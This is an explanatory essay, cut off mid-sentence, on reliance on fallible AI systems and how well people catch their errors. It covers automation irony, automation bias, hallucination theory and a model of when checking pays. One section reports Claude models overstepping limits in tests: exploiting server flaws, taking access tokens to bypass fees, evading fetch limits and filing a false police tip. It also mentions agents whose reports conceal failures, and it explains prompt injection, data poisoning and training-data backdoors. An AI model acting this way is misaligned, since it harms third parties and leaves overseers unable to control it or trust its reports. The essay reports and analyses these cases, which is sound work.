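# Dependence on AI systems that make mistakes, and whether people can catch the mistakes

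## The argument and the terms it uses

People now hand much of their reading, writing, programming and record-keeping to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these are large language models, programs that produce text and code in reply to written requests. The systems make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes manipulate them. A common argument is that relying on them weakens people's ability to notice the mistakes, and that a society that relies on them heavily enough may be unable to function when they fail. The idea appeared in fiction before there were computers, and the engineering literature on it goes back to the 1980s.

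Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes an ordinary case of such reliance. An office worker asks an AI assistant whether a clause in a contract would hold up in court. The assistant gives a confident explanation with citations to legal precedent, along with a small notice that the tool makes mistakes and that a professional should check what it says. The worker quickly skims the answer and relies on it when writing to the other party.

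Suppose one of the precedents does not exist. It is a hallucination, meaning false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact. The worker does not know contract law, the recipient does not look the case up, and the company signs. This is a silent failure, in which an AI system gives wrong output and nobody notices before somebody uses it. The invented precedent is also an escaped error, meaning an error in AI output that gets past a check (here, a skim) and is then used.

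Now suppose the precedents are all sound but the assistant is down that morning. This is loss of service, which covers any case in which an AI system stops working, its supplier withdraws it, or its users cannot reach it. Everyone knows what has happened, and the worker may or may not have another way to get the clause read.

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI output is sometimes wrong, by accident or because somebody has manipulated the system.
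2. Users miss many of the errors.
3. Reliance on AI reduces the skill that people need in order to notice errors.
4. Other checks, such as a second AI system or a court, do not fill the gap.
5. Failures hit many users at once, and little fallback capacity remains.

The conclusion is that society may be unable to function when AI systems fail.

The last premise uses two more terms. Fallback capacity means the people, records and procedures that allow work to continue without the AI system. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. For example, if a thousand firms send their contract questions to the same model, they are all exposed to its flaws.

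All five premises are matters of degree, and the argument depends heavily on what "sometimes", "many" and "little" mean. The premises could all be true in a mild form and the conclusion still be false. For example, a firm that lets through one bad clause in five hundred bears a cost similar to that of its staff's own mistakes, but it will probably survive.

Silent failure requires errors, users who miss them, and no other check that catches them. It can happen without any loss of skill, as with Stein's office worker, who never knew contract law. But if lawyers lose skill, they move closer to the office worker's position, and a steady rate of uncaught errors could become a rising one. For silent failure to threaten a whole society rather than one firm, errors have to occur in a great many places at once.

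The argument about loss of service does not depend on errors, since a flawless system can still go down. It depends on many users losing the system at once, with too little fallback capacity to serve them. The claim that fallback capacity is too small often assumes that people lack the skill to do the work themselves, which is not quite the third premise's claim about catching errors. Many people can tell that a translation is bad but could not produce a good one. So evidence that people have become worse at catching errors does not establish that they would be helpless in an outage. The remedies also differ, since a contract with a second supplier is a sensible precaution against outages but does little for someone who never reads the output.

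A silent failure can also lead to a loss of service. Suppose a hospital discovers that its AI system has been getting drug doses wrong for months. Switching the system off would end the service it provides, and without fallback capacity the hospital would have to either keep using a system it knows is faulty or stop doing the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation weakens the skill it still requires. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She reported no new experiment and drew on earlier research on operators, with some examples from the flight deck.

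A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are to watch the automatic system to check that it is working, and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A once-experienced operator who has since only watched may now be inexperienced, and will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. The operator's knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often.

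An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. And since a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, the person stepping in needs more skill than average.

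Monitoring an automated process does not give operators the practice they lack, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the owners install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. At most, the operator can say whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge described this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone controlling the process by hand can do.

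Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have provided the practice. Bainbridge also described never-skilling, though not by that name. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of 1983, and there was some concern that the next generation would have no chance to learn the skills those plants relied on. Doctors today seem more worried about never-skilling than about deskilling. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% had that concern about themselves. The survey measures worry rather than skill loss, and people may overrate their own abilities.

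Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers would not take that suggestion seriously. Designers should make sure that automatic systems "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Language models do badly by this standard, since an invented precedent looks just like a real one. Bainbridge also warned against the popular idea of deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would then stop trusting it. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that someone places in the work to measure whether a checker finds them, carry a similar risk. Whoever uses them has to keep the test from reducing the trust it is meant to examine.

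The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This still seems relevant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to the subject because, in their view, society had become highly dependent on complex technological systems.

Not all of this applies to AI assistants. In Bainbridge's hardest cases, people have only seconds or minutes to respond, and Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The office worker with the contract clause probably had several hours.

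Bainbridge's argument fits more closely for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps, such as editing files or making purchases, with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to them directly. The user of an agent has to get a job done and also act as its overseer, a person whose task is to check, correct or stop an AI system. The agent produces plans and intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and it requests approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper is a position paper and describes some of the evidence on agents as early.

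At software firms, people are already shifting from doing the work to monitoring it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After agents arrived, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Bainbridge would have predicted the extra checking work, though perhaps not that reviewers would do it so diligently. They are evidently still finding problems, but we can't tell from the number of revisions how many they miss.

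### Automation bias

People overlook a machine's errors because of automation bias as well as boredom. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions, or its lack of alerts, over other available evidence. Aviation psychologists named it in the 1990s, when they studied pilots who had an automated aid and other instruments to check it against. Pilots make errors of omission when the aid raises no alert and they fail to act on a problem that the instruments show. They make errors of commission when they follow a wrong suggestion. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that pilots in the classic simulator studies made both kinds of error, and gives error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the error was available.

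Both kinds of error occur with text. The worker who accepts an invented precedent makes an error of commission. If the same worker asks for the risky clauses in a contract, gets three of the four, and never reads the fourth, that is an error of omission. It is probably harder to catch, because the answer contains nothing false to look up.

Stein argues that AI has spread automation bias from experts to everyone else. A doctor can often recognise an implausible recommendation, but many chatbot users have no independent standard and judge an answer by how well it reads. The point is good, but "bias" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. The definition requires that other evidence be available, and somebody who knows no law would have to spend an hour on research or pay a lawyer to get it. Stein concedes that not checking is often efficient, given the effort involved.

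Stein also suggests that better systems can make matters worse, because users grow careless after a long run of correct answers. They may well do so, but that does not mean more errors get through. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half the errors, 5% of its answers do damage. If the system improves to 2% and the user stops checking, 2% do damage. The sensible aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the system is right on the task at hand. The task matters because an assistant may be excellent at grammar and poor at case law, yet use the same tone for both.

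### How far reliance has gone

ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly active users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. By December 2026 the company was reporting 1.2 billion. The actual number of people may be somewhat lower, because Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

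Dependence on AI has gone furthest in programming. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), over 15,000 professional developers estimated how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, agents wrote about 47% of it outright, while developers wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% with none. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges. One developer in five wrote no code without AI. JetBrains (2026) also reported from the same survey that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

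At some of the companies that build AI, the share of code written by AI is well above average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

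The American Medical Association's headline figure for AI use among American doctors is 81%, but this includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The other 72% had brought at least one use into their practice. Much of this use is for paperwork and reading. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

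Figures for lawyers' use of AI vary with the question asked. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% use AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use it at least once a week. Thomson Reuters asked specifically about generative AI in its 2026 survey and found that 41% of law firms were using it. Among the survey's government respondents, 32% were using generative AI, up from 13% a year earlier.

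People are relying on AI systems in new ways as well as relying on them more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes personal agents, made available to Plus subscribers in December 2026, that take on continuing responsibilities such as watching household bills for unexpected increases. A user who delegates that job may stop looking at the bills, and will then have no particular time to check the agent's work.

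### Use and dependence

None of these figures measures dependence. People depend on an AI system when they cannot do the work acceptably without it, and someone may use a system all day without depending on it. The World Economic Forum article proposes the right test for an overseer, which is whether that person could still do the job without the AI, but adoption surveys do not include such a test.

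How much people use AI can be a poor guide to how much they depend on it. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers generate over 80% of their code with agents, a larger share than among juniors. These senior developers learned to program by hand, and presumably most of them still could, at least for a while. By contrast, one of Stein's examples is a small business owner whose spreadsheets run on formulas that an AI model wrote and the owner does not fully understand. That owner may consult the model only twice a year but be unable to manage without it.

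People's own reports do not settle the matter either. Bloomberg Law concluded from its survey that AI is not eroding lawyers' skills. That is mildly reassuring, but a lawyer who has not worked without AI for some time has had little chance to find out whether those skills have declined. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

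An organisation can also depend on AI even if its staff lose no skills. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years for the same work. Without Claude, that engineer might still be able to write any one of the fixes, but a company that had made commitments assuming such work takes weeks would need many more engineers to meet those commitments.

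## How AI output comes to be wrong, by accident or by manipulation

AI output is sometimes wrong, usually by accident. Researchers now have a fairly good theory of how hallucinations arise.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text and learns to assign a probability to any passage, which lets it produce new text resembling the collection. In post-training, the developers adjust this base model so that it follows instructions, answers questions and states fewer falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation of hallucination for each stage.

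### Errors that begin in pretraining

Training text contains many mistakes, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-trained base model will make certain kinds of error even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with judging. In the judging task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this, because it assigns each statement a probability. We pick a cutoff and count everything above it as valid. The result is then roughly:

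error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose there are a million possible false statements, the cutoff is a probability of one in a million, and the model puts 10% of the false statements above it. Each of those 100,000 statements has a probability of more than one in a million, so the model will write one of them more than 10% of the time. But false statements make up only half of the judging test, so the same fault produces an error rate of only 5% there. Mistakes in the other direction, where the model puts a true statement below the cutoff, lead to the same bound by a slightly longer argument.

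The exact inequality subtracts two corrections from the right-hand side. The first is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, where there are 364 wrong answers for each right one. The second measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining tends to keep this small, since a model with a large mismatch could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

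A base model makes mistakes where valid statements are hard to tell from false ones. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species that appear in the record only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20%. Similarly,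 a training text with many one-off facts has probably left out many others, and a base model can only guess at those.

DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3, but this error had a different cause. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, counted correctly. A better model can fix this kind of mistake, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that nobody wrote down.

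*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to this line of theory, notes that the framework behind the original version of the one-off result has no notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the training text may contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. They expect error rates with real text to be higher than their minimum.

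None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem covers base models, but the public mostly uses models that have had post-training, which is supposed to remove falsehoods.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how benchmarks are scored. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

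If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero, even when the model is guessing someone's birthday and has one chance in 365 of being right.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, and would guess right on a quarter of the other 40. A model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 70 but also gives 30 false answers. The benchmark ranks the guessing model higher, and a developer who trains for the benchmark will get more models like it.

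A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each wrong answer costs one point, the guesser gets 70 − 30 = 40 and the abstainer still gets 60. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

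The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much as long as the main tests reward guessing instead of admitting uncertainty.

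The argument about incentives is good and its arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The paper has no experiment showing that a model hallucinates less when developers change the marking. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if something inside the model tracks how likely it is to be right, and there are signs that something does. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right, though post-training made the match worse. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

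### How often current chatbots are wrong

The best recent figures for named chatbots concern voting. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, has been asking seven chatbots real voters' questions for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for the American public radio network NPR, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

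Error rates differed widely between chatbots. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the overall average implies that the other four (Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews, and Perplexity) averaged about 7%. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

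Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website, McQue reported. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

A second test measured factual accuracy in answers about the news. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, an undated article on research by a group called Forum AI, reports scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for xAI's Grok. ChatGPT scored well above Claude on both tests, but the news figures deserve less weight than the voting results, and companies replace their models every few months.

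Claude did poorly on this task even though it writes most of Anthropic's own code. A programmer can run code and see whether it fails, but a user gets no similar sign of error when a chatbot gets a county's deadline wrong. Someone who learned to trust Claude at work would therefore trust it too much for this task.

Chatbots seem to be improving on election questions. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) asked expert testers to rate several models' answers to voters. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of testers rated about half the answers inaccurate. One model told users that Californians could vote by text message. The questions and raters differed from those in 2026, so the fall from about half to 14% is only a rough guide. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier voters would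 have been better off with an ordinary web search, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. Velez also pointed out that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching in the county clerk's office. For voters who would otherwise guess, a 14% error rate is perhaps not bad, though it would be for an official source.

### Why the errors are hard to see

A wrong deadline in an AI's answer looks the same as a right one, whereas we can often tell from the way people talk whether they know a subject. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human mistakes come in clusters. People make more mistakes at the edge of what they know and when they are tired, and someone who makes calculus mistakes will usually admit to being unsure about calculus. Institutions have built their checks around this pattern. Casinos, for instance, rotate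 their dealers because dealers start to make mistakes when they do the same job for too long.

Language models make mistakes that seem to be scattered across all subjects, including ones where no human expert would go wrong. Their wrong answers are worded as confidently as their right ones. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a model might be as likely to write that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

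They wrote this in January 2025, and it was probably an exaggeration even then. If Kalai and colleagues are right, errors are most common for facts that rarely appear in print. But users cannot see how often a fact appeared in the training text, so to them the errors are effectively random. Reading the difficult parts closely and skimming the rest is sensible with a junior colleague's draft, but a reviewer who does this with AI output could easily miss an error in an easy part.

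References help less than one would hope. A reader can catch an invented legal citation by looking it up, but a real source that the model has misdescribed is harder to catch because the link works and the title fits. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) spent two days testing where Claude's answers about web pages came from, and found that most of the time it had not read the page. Anthropic keeps a blocklist of sites, and Claude could not fetch pages from the BBC or Reddit, among others. Some sites block Claude themselves, and security services block almost anything that is not a real browser. Saxton's tests were small, informal and limited to one tool, but they suggest that a reference can go wrong simply because the model answers from a summary or something like memory and then links to a page it never opened.

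An error of omission gives the reader no false statement to check. Such errors also occur in AI answers to voting questions, and some of the flawed answers could have led a voter to skip a required step.

### Errors in the work of agents

A chatbot's user can see the whole answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before it reports back. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, independently each time, and corrects none of them, the chance of at least one mistake after 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Real agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic for tasks such as programming, where a failed test reveals the problem. In other tasks, a wrong figure at step 3 can affect every later step.

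Mitchell and colleagues list several ways an AI agent can make mistakes. It may call a software tool that does not exist, give a real tool the wrong settings, or misreport what the tool returned. The agent's report on its own work may also be wrong, and researchers have found reports that conceal failures. So a user who reads only the final report relies on the agent to disclose its own mistakes.

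Even the companies that build AI agents do not read most of what their agents do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of everything a model did in a run. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute during office hours would have needed more than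 75 years. The wider scan found nothing else as severe.

Similar behaviour appeared in government testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, with the usual cyber safeguards off.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

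On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a further set of cases, less severe but closer to everyday agent work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

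Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

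The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. In an automated test, it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms. On July 18 it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

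*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted. The police say they heard about it on October 7, but a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8. The department called it "unacceptable" that the city had to wait two months for anyone to detect and report the tip.

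A filter stopped the tip before anyone used it, so it was not quite an escaped error. But no person recognised it as false. The police did not know they had it, and Anthropic did not know its test had sent it. If the tip had got past the filter, it would have looked like hundreds of other vague tips, and a detective might have spent a day on it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the same kind of testing also sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The government had processed none of them when the error was discovered.

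Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. It thought the police tip was different, because there Claude was only producing example content for the exercise and was not trying to mislead anyone. This seems plausible, but it makes little difference to the police department, since a system that treats a real form as an exercise can file a false report without intending to.

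Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported, from the police account, that the company also shut down the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future ones. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. New blocking software stopped all the described cases when the company tried it on them, but this was a weak test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

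Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, noted that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed, so nobody outside the company can work out how common such actions are. The review began in July and was still going on when the report came out.

### Manipulation

All these errors happened without anyone wanting them. Outsiders can also cause errors on purpose, and they can do it without breaking into anything.

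Prompt injection is the manipulation of an AI assistant through text it reads, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. When somebody asks an assistant to summarise an email, the language model receives the request and the email as a single stream of text, and it has no dependable way to treat only the request as an instruction. A stranger who puts instructions in the email may therefore be able to redirect the assistant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, and advised them to design systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. The danger grows with what the system can do, so a manipulated agent with access to someone's email and bank account can cause much more harm than a chatbot that only summarises text.

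In data poisoning, someone plants false or malicious material in the text a model learns from. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*), cited by Kalai and colleagues, replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the problem.

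An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents planted in the training text were enough to give a model a hidden fault. The number stayed roughly the same for models of very different sizes, so the larger volume of text used to train bigger models did not dilute the attack. The fault was harmless, making the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading systems. It remains uncertain whether the result applies to subtler faults, or to developers who filter their data well.

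The easiest way to manipulate a chatbot's answers is to publish false web pages for it to find. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so someone who fills the results with a false story can influence the answer without changing the model. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Gemini traced one claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame for a military strike. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Chatbots may do worse on a fresh story, because no fact-checker has yet published a correction for them to find.

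In all these cases the user sees an ordinary answer. The hidden instruction was in a document that the assistant read for the user, and the model was trained on the planted text months earlier. An answer that draws on a seeded web page may even include a working link to that page. A user who asks the same assistant to confirm the answer may get the same falsehood from the same source.

Manipulated errors also differ from accidental ones in where they fall, because an attacker chooses which answers will be wrong. An average error rate, such as 14% on voting questions, describes accidental errors reasonably well but may not reveal manipulated ones. A model could be right on 999 questions out of 1,000 and wrong on the one that somebody paid to influence, and its average score would barely change.

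## How much checking is worth doing

A user who thoroughly checks everything an AI system produces can easily spend more time checking than the errors would have wasted. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model of when to stop. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

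### The model

An AI system writes a draft, and a worker checks it before somebody uses it. The model needs four quantities, with all times in minutes:

- q, the probability that the draft contains an error
- k, the average time it takes to find an error that is there
- R, the time it takes to repair an error the worker has found
- c, the time it costs somebody to deal with an error that escapes, which is more than R

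If the worker checks for V minutes, the chance of finding an error that is present is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and fifteen finds 95%. The share of drafts that go out with an error in them is

q(1 − s) = q × exp(−V/k)

Another minute of checking is worth it if it saves more than a minute later. The first minute has roughly a 1/k chance of finding an error that is there, the draft contains one with probability q, and finding it saves c − R minutes. So checking pays only if q is above

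threshold = k/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the worker should keep going until the share of drafts that go out with an error has fallen to the threshold. That takes

V = k × ln(q/threshold)

Suppose k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so that an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of the system's drafts are wrong, a worker with calibrated trust checks each one for about 12 minutes and misses errors in 0.85% of drafts. Checking, repairs and escaped errors take about 18 minutes a draft on average, compared with 60 minutes if the worker doesn't check.

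Now suppose the worker believes the system's error rate is 1%, a tenth of the true rate. By the same formula, the worker would check each draft for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of drafts would go out wrong. This saves about 12 minutes per draft in checking and repairs but loses about 46 to the extra errors that get through, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes. A manager who looked only at the time each worker spent would think the second one was better.

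Trusting a system too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A worker who thinks the system is ten times worse than it is wastes about 7 minutes a draft. Someone who is unsure how good a system is is therefore better off leaning towards distrust, at least when errors are as harmful as they are here.

### Where the model comes from

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) recounts how Bernard Koopman and colleagues developed this mathematics for the US Navy during the Second World War to hunt submarines. Koopman described it in a confidential report in 1946, and *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) presented similar results using a different method.

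Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, shows where the exponential curve comes from. A searcher who can see a strip of width W wanders along a path of length L through an area A. Cut the path into N short pieces. Each piece has a chance of WL/(NA) of finding the target, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − WL/(NA))^N

which approaches exp(−WL/A) as the pieces get shorter. Returns diminish because a random path keeps crossing water that the searcher has already covered. A person who reads a draft without much of a system probably does something similar.

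Koopman studied how to divide a limited search between several areas, and found that the searcher should ignore any area where the target is too unlikely to be. With two areas, all the effort should go to the more promising one, unless using it all there without success would make that area the less promising of the two. Lijo's worker has only one area to search, the draft, and stops when the time would be better spent on something else.

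### Better systems save time

The model has an odd consequence. As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, a calibrated worker lets the same share of errors through however good the system is. With the same k, R and c as before, the figures are:

| System's error rate | Calibrated worker: checking time | Calibrated worker: drafts that go out wrong | Worker who trusts ten times too much: checking time | Worker who trusts ten times too much: drafts that go out wrong |
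|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | none | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A better system lets the calibrated worker finish sooner, but the finished work has no fewer errors unless the system's own error rate is below 0.85%. The worker always stops checking at that rate, because another minute of checking would save less than a minute.

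The result depends on the worker having calibrated trust, noticing that the system has improved, and checking less in response. The over-trusting worker in the table was hardly checking to begin with, so as the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of drafts that go out wrong falls from 8.5% to 1%.

We can get cleaner work from a calibrated worker by making checking easier. If sources, tests or a clearer layout cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to about 0.42%. At a 10% error rate, the worker then checks for about 8 minutes instead of 12 and lets half as many errors through. By the same formula, if the worker lost skill and k rose to 10 minutes, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and the worker would spend longer checking and still let twice as many errors through.

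### When checking can stop

Below the threshold, the worker should stop checking, but nobody can know that a system is below the threshold without checking a lot of its drafts. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, we need

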